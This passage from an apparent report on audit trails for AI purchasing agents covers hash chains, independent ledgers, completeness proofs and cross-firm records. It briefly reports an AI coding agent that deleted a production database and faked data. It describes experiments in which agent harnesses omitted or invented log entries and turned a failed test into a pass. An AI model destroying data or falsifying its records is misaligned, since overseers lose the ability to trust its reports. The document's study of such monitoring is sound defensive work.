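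Wrong statements also remain in records. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident entry with machine-written text, still refers to "permanent data loss". Someone who read only that entry would conclude that the deletion was irreversible.

An agent may lack the information to determine whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on two small open models in 2,880 pairs of runs. In the first run of each pair, everything worked, and the agents completed 83.5% of the tasks. In the second, the outside system carried out the action but its confirmation was lost, and the agents completed only 46.7% of the tasks they had completed in the first. Agents that simply tried again caused a duplicate effect in 53.3% of runs. Commercial models showed a similar gap between doing a task and recovering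 from a fault.

If the connection had dropped at 10:20:08, the negotiating agent might have ordered the valves twice. One remedy is to attach a unique key to each order, so that the supplier's system can recognise a repeat. Sah and colleagues found no duplicates in the three tasks where the receiving system checked such keys, but the keys had no effect where the system ignored them.

So only supplier D's system can show whether an order exists, when it took effect and how long the manufacturer has to cancel it. The manufacturer should copy those facts into the record as soon as the order goes through.

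```
action          order V-17-0312, 186,000 euros, supplier D
took effect     12 March 2026, 10:20:09, by D's order system
free to cancel  until 13 March 2026, 10:20:09
15% charge      27,900 euros, until dispatch (planned 13 April)
after dispatch  return only, if D agrees
who can cancel  purchasing manager or head of purchasing
source          D's order confirmation and terms of sale
                (copies attached), read 12 March, 10:21
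agent's view    "can be cancelled at any time" (not used)
```

The agent's own statement has a separate line because a reviewer may want to know what the manager read on the screen. The dispatch date needs checking again before anyone relies on it. If D finishes the valves a week early, the chance to cancel for 27,900 euros ends on 6 April, and the manufacturer's systems will not show that it has ended.

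## Whether the record is complete

Supplier D's order confirmation is good evidence because the manufacturer did not write it and can't change the original. Most of the decision record has no such outside confirmation. The manufacturer's software wrote the 45 entries for the suppliers dropped at screening, and the manufacturer has held the file ever since. By September, somebody may have changed K's entry, or the software may have left out other entries from the start. A record has integrity if nobody has altered it, and it is complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. Firms can protect integrity cheaply with standard techniques, but these do little to ensure completeness.

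### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

In a hash chain, each entry of a log also stores the hash of the previous entry. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposed a log format for agents on this principle, in an Internet-Draft that expired in September 2026. The hash stored in entry *n* is

*p*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ₋₁)

where H is a standard hash function and *r*ₙ₋₁ is the whole previous entry, including the hash stored in it. With invented hashes, part of the screening log might look like this.

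```
entry 17   supplier K; SC-7, version 4; expired 28 February
           hash of entry 16: 5e1c...
entry 18   supplier L; SC-2, version 3; insurance lapsed
           hash of entry 17: a94f...
```

If somebody changes K's date to 28 January, the hash of entry 17 will no longer be a94f, and a reviewer who recalculates it will find the mismatch. But anyone who controls the whole file can also recalculate the hashes in entries 18 to 45, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Changing the last entry doesn't even require that, because no later entry contains its hash.

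The remedy is for somebody else to hold a copy of the latest hash. *Bounded Loops* (2026) argues that the guarantee is exactly as strong as the strongest such witness. A hash on the operator's own screen is weak evidence, and one countersigned by a service that the agents can't reach is much better. If the manufacturer had emailed the final hash to its auditor at noon on 3 March, the auditor could tell if the manufacturer produced a rewritten list in September.

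The outsider should also hold a record of how many entries there are. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a test in which a signed chain exposed changed fields and forged signatures but not the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Without a recorded length, someone could delete the last five of the 45 exclusions and the remaining 40 would appear to be a complete list.

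A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed this exact content. In Sharif's format the key belongs to the agent, so the signature confirms only that the agent's side made the statement. An outside timestamp is a separate service's signed statement that a hash existed at a certain time. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes for timestamping to Haber and Stornetta, who published the idea in 1991. Public logs of website certificates now use related methods across the internet.

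| Protection | What a successful check shows | What may still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Entries match the hashes stored in the file | Someone rewrote an entry and recalculated the rest |
| Chain, with latest hash held outside | No entry has changed since the outsider received the hash | Someone changed an entry before that |
| Signature | The holder of the key signed this content | The holder signed a false statement |
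| Outside timestamp | This content existed by the stated time | The content was already false |

These protections work well against the threats they address. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes 500 attempts to change, delete, reorder or forge entries in a chain that used a secret key, and the check caught all of them. But every attempt altered entries already in the log, so none tested what happens when the software never writes an entry.

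### An unaltered log can have gaps

Suppose a fault in the screening software made it write 44 entries instead of 45, leaving out K. The chain would still link the 44 entries without a break, the signatures would be valid, and the timestamp would correctly give 3 March. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines several of these protections, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It guarantees the integrity of the events that reach it, but does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

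Numbering events before the agent's software can drop them makes some omissions detectable. In *HANSARD* (2026), separate programs monitor model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegations, and number the events on each channel consecutively. If a log jumps from message 31 to message 33, message 32 is missing. This works only on monitored channels, and it cannot reveal suppliers that the search never returned, because they produced no message to number.

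### Why the agent's own log is not enough

Zhao proves that protecting an agent's own log, however well, cannot establish that the log is complete. The argument concerns claims about many actions, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao calls a claim auditable if somebody has fixed four things before reading any evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

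The proof rests on these premises.

1. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it did not take.
2. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge its records.
3. A complete record contains every event of its kind in its period.
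4. A reviewer's method is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

At least two histories fit the premises. In the first, the screening software dropped 44 suppliers, all for good reason, and recorded each one. In the second, it also dropped K for no reason and wrote no entry. The claim "every supplier dropped at screening had broken a rule" is true in the first history and false in the second, but the log is the same in both. A reviewer who has only the log must therefore give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Zhao's lemma states this result for any claim and any records.

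Three conditions for support follow from the lemma. First, the independent records must rule out an unrecorded violation (coverage). If a violation could be added to the history without changing any of these records, no sound method can return "supported". Second, the records must show that each action received the required approval (authorisation). A confirmation in the agent's own chat window does not show this. Third, the reviewer must check completeness separately from integrity. Even an outside copy of the agent's latest hash does not show that the record is complete, because leaving out an action changes neither the agent's entries nor their hash.

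The claim about every email takes much less evidence to refute than to support. Under P-7, the email policy in Zhao's law-office example, email tx-23 alone refutes it even if the rest of the month's records are missing, provided that the authorisation server's log is complete. To support the claim, a reviewer has to know that the list of emails is complete and match every email on it to a grant.

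For email tx-31 in the example, the agent's log lists no grant, and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. Nobody can now find a grant, but one may have existed, so a reviewer would be wrong to report a violation. Zhao gives the verdict "undecidable" and reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

In the other case, the agent's log is signed and chained, passes every check and contains three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost its entry, or a person may have used the account. The gateway's record proves that the fourth email exists but not who sent it. An investigator cannot tell whether the agent broke P-7 until another record, such as the identity of the program that connected to the gateway, establishes who sent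 the email.

The premises are hard to satisfy. A gateway that loses entries when it is busy would violate the second, and so would an administrator who could edit both logs. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. Sufficiency would require something more, such as a gateway that no email can bypass.

### Testing "no eligible supplier was excluded"

Suppose the manufacturer replies to K that no eligible supplier was excluded. Nobody can check this claim, because it doesn't define "eligible" or name any records. Zhao's method would turn it into something like the following.

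```
claim      Every supplier in the registry copy of 2 March that was
           eligible on 3 March was sent a request for quotes.
eligible   sells industrial valves, delivers to Germany, and meets
           SC-1 to SC-8 in the versions in force at 09:14
records    registry copy            (IT department)
           certificates             (certifying bodies)
           versions of the rules    (legal department)
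           requests sent            (mail gateway, IT department)
verdict    contradicted: one eligible supplier got no request
           supported: all 225 suppliers without a request fail
           a named condition
           undecidable: anything else
```

The rewording makes the claim easier to check because a mail gateway records the 15 requests but can't record an exclusion. Subtracting the 15 suppliers that were sent requests from the 240 in the registry leaves 225 to examine, even if the agents wrote nothing about them. The definition of an eligible supplier omits SC-9 because no record can establish whether a supplier seems unlikely to deliver on time. A supplier dropped only under SC-9 therefore counts as eligible, and the manufacturer would have to admit excluding an eligible supplier or replace SC-9 with a measurable limit.

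A reviewer who wants to refute the manufacturer's claim should start with the 11 suppliers that matched the search but fell past its limit of 60 results. Nobody screened them. The agent screened the other 60, and 15 of them, or one in four, passed. If each of the 11 had the same chance of passing, independently of the others, the probability that none was eligible would be 0.75¹¹, or about 4%. The claim is therefore probably false, and a reviewer could find that out without opening K's file.

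The registry copy gives K's expiry date as 28 February. If the certifying body's own register shows that K renewed on 27 February, and K met the other conditions, K's case is enough to contradict the claim. If the certifying body keeps no history and no dated certificate survives, K's case cannot be decided. The valve maker with the outdated category code counts as eligible if "sells industrial valves" refers to its products, but not if it refers to its registry code. The manufacturer has to choose one meaning before it looks at the results.

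Which records count as independent depends on who is checking them. The manufacturer's own auditor is auditing the purchasing team and its agents, so records from the IT department's mail gateway count as independent. K is in dispute with the whole firm and has no reason to trust one department more than another, so for K only records from the certifying bodies and the 15 suppliers that received requests are independent.

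### A ledger outside the agent's software

Zhao's model allows an agent's software to omit events but not to invent them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested software that did both. They ran 14 programming tasks on five harnesses, the programs that run an agent and write its log. In the most direct test, they gave one harness, Aider, a hash chain over its log and made it falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed it over the false entries.

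A harness has to call a model and act on a computer, whatever it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues recorded both from outside the harness, using one program to log every request to the model and every reply, and another to log every process started and every file changed. They kept this ledger where the harness couldn't alter it and compared it with the harness's log. The comparison revealed omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and inventions or rewrites, which appeared only in the log. It caught all 28 falsified runs.

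That was an easy test, since the researchers had planted the falsehoods and knew what they looked like. In a harder one, they altered one item in each of 115 logs in five formats and had the software examine each log separately, without the original. It found 109 of the 115 alterations. It also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs, which fell to one only after the researchers extended the list of harmless differences to ignore. They then fixed the rules before making 84 more runs of the same tasks with GPT-5.5. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for inventions raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs.

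The ledger also revealed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the logs lacked tool calls that the model had made, for this or a similar reason. Everything in those logs was true, and they appeared complete.

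Reading the logs carefully is a poor substitute for comparing them with the ledger. Claude Sonnet 5, working from the logs alone, identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. Dai and colleagues also gave three AI examiners the ledger together with the log and asked them what had gone wrong in each run. The examiners did no better than with the log alone: their rates of naming the fault went from 91%, 74% and 81% to 89%, 72% and 80%. This test covered only diagnosing faults, not finding alterations, but it still suggests that a firm should have a program compare the two records and not just give both to a compliance officer to read.

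The ledger also has gaps. Dai and colleagues made a harness change a failed test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the record of model traffic also showed a pass. The other part of the ledger revealed the change because the test program had ended with an error code. An operator who controls the ledger could also rewrite it. To check for this, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly.

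For the valve purchase, a ledger of model traffic would show how many profiles reached the screening agent's model. If the software had cut the last eight to save space, the ledger would contain 52. Only the registry's own log of the query could show how the search lost 180 suppliers, because the registry's filter dropped them before any model could read about them. The detection rates may also not apply to a purchase that takes ten days, because they come from programming tasks of at most seven minutes.

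### Matching decisions to effects

*Cedulon Decision Profile* (Dogru, 2026) proposes a similar comparison between decisions and what then happened. The party that decides whether an agent may act signs a record of each "allow", "deny" or "defer" decision. A separate list, called an effect extract, contains everything that happened on a channel, such as every message a mail system sent. Each allowed action must match exactly one effect with the same reference, content and type, and each refusal must match none.

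For the request for quotes that K might have received, there are six possible combinations.

| Decision on record | K got a request | K got no request |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Match, if the content is the same | Error: decision without effect |
| Deny or defer | Error: effect against refusal | Match |
| None | Error: effect without decision | Nothing to report |

If the software never recorded a decision about supplier K and never wrote to K, then K appears in neither list and the comparison passes. The same was true of the 180 suppliers that the search left out. The method can expose a forbidden message or an unapproved order, but it can't expose an unrecorded exclusion, because excluding a supplier produces nothing in any channel that could be checked against the record.

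A recorded refusal for K is harder to confirm than an allowed order. Matching an allowed order to its effect confirms the order's content, but matching a refusal to the absence of a message confirms only that nothing happened, which would also be true if the software had crashed before it got to K. Dogru's comparison also ignores the sequence of events, so the manufacturer could write a refusal for K in September and date it 3 March, and the refusal would still match. An outside timestamp on the March log would prevent this.

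The manufacturer can use the mail gateway to catch missing messages, but to catch missing refusals it needs a third list, the registry copy of the 240 candidate suppliers. Dogru already requires a report to publish the numbers of allowed actions and refusals. If the manufacturer also requires exactly one decision per supplier, the totals must be 15 allowed and 225 refused, and a program can name any supplier that has no decision.

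The comparison also depends on who supplies the effect extract. If the party that signs the decisions also produces the extract, it can leave out effects that don't fit, and no signature check will reveal the omission. Dogru therefore treats the result as conditional unless the two parties are known to be independent, and notes that one party may hold both keys. A dishonest firm could also continue the same chain in two ways and show one version to K and the other to an auditor. Each version would pass verification, and only a witness that held copies of the firm's checkpoints could expose the difference.

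The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 9 March 2027. Its software handles 20 test cases and a few sample files from a message log, but Dogru has not yet tried it on a live channel.

### What it costs

Checking and signing every call takes very little time. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for *Aegis* over 1,000 consecutive calls, and 99% of the calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. If the agents made 2,000 tool calls to buy the valves, the total delay would be about 17 seconds over ten days. False alarms would probably cause more delay. Aegis wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate it would stop 24 of the 2,000, and some of those might wait hours for a person to review them.

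Other systems have produced figures of the same order or lower, as the table shows.

| System | Added time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | 0.17 ms per request | One laptop, no heavy load |
| *Proof of Execution* (2026) | 2.7 ms per run | Prototype with a fairly simple policy |
| *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) | 0.04 to 0.06 ms per log entry | Test version, log held in memory |
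| The same design in a real product | 6.3 ms per log entry | Log written to a database, 20 entries |

Writing an entry took more than 100 times as long in the real product as in the test version, so a firm should treat prototype figures with caution. Even 6.3 milliseconds is negligible beside a model call of several seconds. In *Proof of Execution*, an extra 2.7 milliseconds lengthened the shortest run by 65.9%, a high percentage because that run involved very little work.

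All these figures are for sealing or checking what passes through one system. Aegis signs and chains its records, which puts them at the highest level on the integrity scale that Nian and colleagues use, but a call that bypasses Aegis leaves no entry. Nian and colleagues developed Aegis themselves, and their test with consecutive calls doesn't show how it performs when hundreds of agents use it at once. An independent record takes extra storage. The ledger that Dai and colleagues kept for their GPT-5.5 runs took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, although 1.08 times would have been enough.

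A firm can also test completeness directly by causing faults on purpose. *Mandato* (2026) sets out a plan to restart the logging software, cut off the services it relies on, and then measure what share of the calls that reached the outside system appear in the log. The target is 100%, and any gap counts as a defect. The manufacturer could run the same test on its mail gateway in an afternoon.

### What existing software records

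Nian and colleagues also cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from a model. They argue that a program with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, since an attacker who can run commands through it may also be able to alter its logs.

The number is weak evidence about record-keeping. Each finding is a scanner's warning about a possible security flaw, not a missing log entry, and only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. In *Agent Audit*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) tested the scanner on 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised six false alarms, but they had built the test themselves, and the scanner mainly reads Python code. The scan included no commercial products, and a project may have more findings simply because it has more code.

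Dai and colleagues had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks to see what records they kept, quoting the file and line behind each verdict. A model from a second vendor then repeated the check. Neither model found a framework that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks kept only a log that the software wrote about itself, and the other 13 lacked even that. A manufacturer that builds its purchasing agents on one of these frameworks will have to add an independent record itself, and the easiest place to start is the logs that its mail gateway and supplier registry may already keep.

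## Reconstructing a decision that crosses several firms

The mail gateway and the supplier registry both belong to the manufacturer, so its auditor can ask for their logs. This changes when other firms carry out part of the purchase. Suppose the manufacturer buys its valves on an online marketplace, which lists the 240 suppliers, runs the search and suspends any supplier that breaks its rules. The manufacturer's agents use a model rented from a provider to screen the 60 suppliers that the search returns. The agents then negotiate with supplier D's sales agent, which is also a program, and a payment firm sends D the money.

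Purchases like this are still uncommon. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, and found that the companies rarely connected agents on purpose, even between their own departments. Pactum's agents already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. A firm can also end up in such a system without noticing. If D replaces its sales staff with an agent, the manufacturer's agents will be dealing with a program that the manufacturer doesn't control.

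### What each firm can show

| Question | Manufacturer | Marketplace | Supplier D | Model provider | Payment firm | No firm alone can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was a candidate, and where did each drop out? | From the 60 on | From 240 to 60 | Only D | Names in the prompts, if stored | Only D | The path from 240 suppliers to one |
| Which rule applied? | Its own | Its own | Its own | No | Payment rules | Whose rule took precedence |
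| Which agent acted? | Its own agents | Account that searched | Its sales agent | Customer account, model version | Account that paid | The chain across firms |
| On whose authority? | Its mandates | No | Authority to buy | No | Authority to pay | Who authorised the marketplace's exclusions |
| Who could have stepped in? | Its own staff | Its own staff | Its own staff | No | Its own staff | Who could have put K back at every step |
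| What could be undone? | Its copy of D's terms | Deadline for restoring a listing | Cancellation terms, dispatch date | No | Refund period | The last moment when K could still have won |

Joining the five sets of records would fill most of the last column, but two gaps could remain. If no contract establishes whether the marketplace's certificate rule or the manufacturer's takes precedence, no log will show which one did. The marketplace also suspends suppliers under its own terms, so there may be no mandate from the manufacturer for a suspension.

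A legal analysis published by Mondaq describes similar disputes over agents' purchases, in which the buyer, the merchant, the platform and the payment company each have a plausible story and part of the record. D can say it received a valid order, and the payment firm can say it saw a valid credential. Payment mandates such as those in AP2 would support both claims, but the manufacturer could still be right that its agent bought the wrong valves.

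### Matching one firm's log to another's

An auditor first has to find the entries that belong to the same purchase. The manufacturer calls it V-17, the marketplace logs it as request 88213, D issues quote Q-4471, and the model provider and payment firm assign their own numbers. The payment is easy to match because D probably received only one payment of exactly 186,000 euros that week. The screening is harder to match if the manufacturer sent the model provider hundreds of calls in the same minute.

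Valid credentials aren't enough to reconstruct a decision that crosses several firms if they omit earlier links in the delegation chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

Even matched messages can be ambiguous, like the note about K that the orchestrating agent misread. Fixed fields help only if both firms define them in the same way. Reid and colleagues describe a coffee order with the quantity "18" and the date "03-07-2026". The buyer's agent reads this as 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Both firms log the same data, so comparing their logs doesn't reveal the misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues suggest that each agent state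 the terms as it understands them before either commits, which would also give an auditor both interpretations.

People lose information when they copy text between systems. Suppose D's agent offers a two-year warranty and later cuts it to one year. An employee has already pasted the first offer into a ticket, where a colleague checks and approves it. The ticket contains the wording, but not the message number, the version of the offer or the agent that sent it. By September the manufacturer has an approval and an accepted order, with no sign that they concern different offers. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) identify this gap in *From Conversations to Commitments* and propose that every acceptance contain a hash of the exact offer it answers. The ticket could include the same hash.

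The firms may also delete their records at different times. Suppose D and the model provider delete theirs after 30 days, the manufacturer deletes its trace after 90 and the marketplace deletes its search logs after 180, while the payment firm keeps payment records for ten years. If K writes on 3 September, its letter arrives four days after the marketplace deleted the search of 3 March. Only the payment firm still has its records, and they contain nothing about K. The firms therefore need to agree on one retention period or exchange copies at the time of the decision, within the limits of data-protection law. They also have to keep a history of their signing keys because, as Eberhardt and Habiba point out, checking an old signature requires evidence of which key was valid when it was made.

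### How the order of two events changes who decided

Suppose that on 12 March the purchasing manager did answer the message about supplier D by clicking "approve" on the marketplace's website. Two firms' logs show the following.

```
10:20:07   marketplace   purchasing manager approves supplier D
10:20:09   supplier D    order V-17-0312 arrives from negotiating agent
```

If the timestamps are taken at face value, the manager chose D and the agent carried out the decision. But if D's clock was four seconds fast, the order arrived at 10:20:05. In that case, the agent chose D by itself and the manager approved an order that already existed, though Mandate M-118 may make the order valid either way.

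*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) suggests treating a timestamp as an interval from *t* − ε to *t* + ε, where ε is the clock's largest likely error. If both clocks are accurate to within half a second, the approval came no later than 10:20:07.5 and the order no earlier than 10:20:08.5, so the approval came first. If D's clock is accurate only to within four seconds, the order could have arrived at any time from 10:20:05 to 10:20:13. The intervals then overlap, and the timestamps do not establish which came first.

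A reviewer needs to know how far apart the firms' clocks could have been. *SoK* (2026), a review of how security tools handle time, notes that any order of events inferred only from different machines' timestamps depends on this limit. Firms may not notice when a clock is wrong. In the experiments in *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems* (2026), clock errors made the apparent order of events unreliable while the system still met its speed targets.

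A link between the two events is better evidence than more precise clocks. If the marketplace issues a random approval number and the order contains it, the approval must have come first. Logical clocks extend this idea to every message. In *AEP* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, each agent has a counter that goes up with every event. Each message includes the sender's current number, and a receiver with a lower counter raises it above that number. An order sent after the approval arrived therefore always has a higher number than the approval. But a higher number doesn't prove that the order was sent after the approval arrived, because an agent that never received the approval might have reached that number through other events.

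Publishing a hash of each log on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain) wouldn't settle a difference of two seconds either. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that the order of entries on the ledger may reflect fees or batching instead of the order of events.

### Trade secrets and self-serving records

The firms also have commercial reasons not to share the information they hold. The manufacturer doesn't want suppliers to know its price limit or how it weighs price against delivery time. D wants to hide its lowest price. The marketplace worries that a rival will copy its supplier list, or that sellers will exploit its ranking formula once they know it.

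Each firm also benefits from keeping the entries that support its case and letting the others expire. D will want to keep proof of a valid order, but has little reason to preserve a message in which its agent overstated what D had in stock.

Eberhardt and Habiba worked through the effects of secrecy in a case where an airline books stranded passengers into three competing hotels. They used signed records on the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. No hotel may see its rivals' terms, so each sees only its own exchange with the airline, and only the airline can connect all three deals. They argue that this would happen with any technology. They did not measure whether a shared record works better than well-kept separate logs.

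In the valve purchase, the manufacturer is in the airline's position. It can join more of the records than anyone else, but it is also the firm K accuses.

### Joining records without revealing everything

The simplest remedy is a shared correlation identifier, a random number that the manufacturer assigns to the purchase and every other firm copies into its logs. But if all 15 suppliers receive the same number, they can discover that they are bidding for the same order, which makes it easier to fix prices. The manufacturer can avoid this by giving each firm a different number and keeping a list that links the numbers. An outsider then has to get that list from the manufacturer to join the firms' records.

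A firm can also commit to a record now and disclose it later. On 3 March the manufacturer could publish a hash of its scoring criteria and reveal the criteria only if there is a dispute. A reviewer could then confirm that nobody had changed them since. The hash has to cover a long random number as well, because three whole-number percentages that add up to 100 allow only 5,151 combinations, which is few enough to guess. The manufacturer must also be limited to one hash per purchase, or it could publish hashes of ten versions and later reveal whichever version suited it best. Publishing a hash doesn't oblige anyone to disclose the content, so a contract or a court has to require disclosure.

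Selective disclosure lets the manufacturer reveal one entry and keep the others secret. The manufacturer hashes each of the 45 exclusions, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash covers the whole list. It publishes that hash on 3 March. In September it can send K its entry and at most six hashes, from which K can recalculate the published hash without learning anything about the other 44 suppliers. This proves that K's entry was on the list, but not that the manufacturer treated everyone equally. K can't tell from its own entry whether the manufacturer kept another supplier whose certificate had also expired, so someone both sides trust has to read the full record.

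### A neutral intermediary

*Agent Flight Recorder* likewise calls for a neutral third party when two organisations disagree about whether an agent's action was authorised. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) makes the intermediary part of the transaction itself. Its author, Babak Hodjat, built a demonstration in which agents look for offers but ordinary code, called the arbiter, sets the price. The buyer's side gives the arbiter a secret maximum price *B*, and each seller's software submits a sealed bid with its minimum price *S*. The arbiter takes the lower of *B* and the seller's list price as the upper limit *U*. If *S* is no higher than *U*, it sets the price halfway between *S* and *U*.

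price = (*U* + *S*) / 2

If D's list price is 210,000 euros, its minimum is 172,000 and the manufacturer's maximum is 200,000, the price is (200,000 + 172,000) / 2 = 186,000 euros. If an arbiter stored the minimum and maximum, neither firm could alter the record, and anyone with access to it could repeat the calculation.

Cognizant concedes, however, that the final price can reveal information about the private limits, and with this formula it can reveal them exactly. D knows its own minimum, so it can calculate 2 × 186,000 − 172,000 = 200,000 and learn the manufacturer's limit before the next purchase. The manufacturer can work out D's minimum in the same way. The arbiter also doesn't stop anyone from lying. If D had given its minimum as 190,000 euros, the price would have been 195,000.

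Cognizant also warns that an arbiter could become a bottleneck and would have to belong to a third party that both sides trust. The more serious limitation for K is that the arbiter receives bids only from sellers that reach the negotiation, so its record would begin after K had been excluded.

### The Legal Context Protocol

The Legal Context Protocol covers the contract terms of a deal between agents. The American Arbitration Association launched it in June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the buyer's agent downloads the seller's terms before committing and checks their hash. The payment record then includes that hash, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. The protocol doesn't slow or block the payment.

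Suppose D raises its cancellation charge from 15% to 25% in April and claims that the higher rate applied to the March order. The manufacturer can hash its saved copy and show that the hash matches the payment record. Under the Legal Context Protocol's rules on versions, the March terms still govern the March order. The hash identifies the terms, but proving when D published them requires a separate, optional timestamp. For confidential terms, D can send a temporary link that works only for this deal. D doesn't have to keep the document online afterwards, so the manufacturer must save it. Agent Legal Context, a related draft, likewise treats a hash as insufficient evidence without the document.

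The Legal Context Protocol's minimum requirements are much weaker than the launch announcement suggests. A pre-launch draft of the protocol's document *The Standard* requires a seller to publish only a link to its terms. Hashes, signatures and links to dispute resolution belong to higher, voluntary levels. At the lowest level, an agent implicitly consents by going ahead with a purchase, and neither side can prove what the terms were. A manufacturer that wants proof of the terms should therefore ask D which level it supports.

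The American Arbitration Association itself says the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable. An opinion piece in Infobae adds that proof of the terms doesn't settle whether the agent had authority to accept them. It warns that selective disclosure can backfire if the other party claims it never had proper notice of the terms. It recommends testing any such scheme in a mock legal dispute, with outside lawyers, before using it for real purchases.

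### Who should keep the joined record

Someone has to get the firms to copy the identifiers, agree on retention periods and hand over their parts of the record. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Under that report's guidance, the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that assigns tasks to agents, is responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across agents and organisations.

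According to Reid and colleagues, how firms should record a decision depends on the rules they share. A firm that runs all the agents keeps the record itself. When several firms accept common rules, by agreement or by joining a platform, the shared framework should provide a common identity system and a tamper-evident log, in which each firm signs the part about its own agents. On the open internet, there may be no common rules and nobody with the standing to issue identities to agents.

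These two approaches can be tested on a purchase that nobody coordinates. The manufacturer's agent publishes a request for valves on the open web. A comparison service's agent recommends twelve suppliers, including D but not K. D's sales agent makes an offer and orders castings from a foundry's agent. Each of the four firms directs only its own agents.

| Setting | Singapore guidance | Reid and colleagues |
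|---|---|---|
| One firm runs all the agents | That firm | That firm |
| Firms trade on a marketplace under its rules | Unclear if the marketplace assigns no tasks | The shared framework, with a signed part from each firm |
| Open web, no common rules | Four operators, with nobody clearly responsible for the links between them | Each firm for its own part, nobody for the whole |

The manufacturer's request started the purchase, but the manufacturer can't make the comparison service record why the service left K out. Calling the manufacturer the orchestrator would therefore stretch the Singapore guidance. Reid and colleagues describe this situation more accurately, although their answer doesn't identify anyone K could write to. They aim to show who is in a position to act, and they make no policy recommendations.

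IETF's *PACT* (2026), a draft protocol for contracts between agents, partly solves this problem without an orchestrator. Each contract includes a signed division of liability, and a contractor's record of its work contains a hash covering its subcontractors' records. Liability passes up the chain, so if the valves failed because of bad castings, the manufacturer could hold D liable and trace the fault to the foundry. But the comparison service is nobody's subcontractor in this chain and K has no contract, so the chain of records covers neither.

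The manufacturer could do more through its contracts, by making every order conditional on the supplier copying the manufacturer's identifier, keeping logs for an agreed period and opening them to an arbitrator. Because it receives every offer, it is the most practical keeper of the joined record, even if it doesn't coordinate other firms' agents. It has less influence over a free comparison service, which may give it only the twelve names. K would have to learn that the manufacturer had used that service, then ask the service why K was missing.

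## What the law already requires firms to record

K could write to both the comparison service and the manufacturer, but neither would usually have to answer. A private company may generally buy its valves from any supplier it likes, and few laws require it to record which suppliers it passed over. Public authorities, lenders, employers and investment firms have stricter duties, which apply whether an employee or an AI agent makes the decision.

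The table shows how much of the six questions each regime obliges a firm to record or disclose.

| Regime | Who was excluded | Rule | Agent | Authority | Chance to step in | Undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public procurement | Every rejected candidate, by name | Reason for each rejection | No | No | No | At least 10 days' wait before signing |
| US lending | Every refused applicant | Main reasons | No | No | No | No |
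| Hiring in California | Applicants in the stored data | If the data show it | If the data show it | No | No | No |
| EU securities trading | No | No | Person or algorithm | Whoever decides for a client | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly | No | Firms must appoint overseers | No |
| Ordinary private purchasing | No | No | No | No | No | No |

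### Duties towards rejected parties

Suppose a German federal ministry had bought the valves. Article 84 of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires a public buyer to write a report on every contract that the directive covers. The report must name the candidates the buyer selected and those it rejected, give the reasons for both, and explain why the winning tender was chosen. If K had applied and failed at the selection stage, its name and the reason would be in the report. Under Article 55, K could also request the reasons in writing, and the ministry would have to provide them within 15 days.

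The ministry must also keep enough documentation to justify its decisions at every stage, including its internal deliberations, for at least three years after the award. Article 84 does not mention software, but if agents do the screening that officials used to discuss in a meeting, their messages arguably count as internal deliberations, and a careful ministry would keep them just as long.

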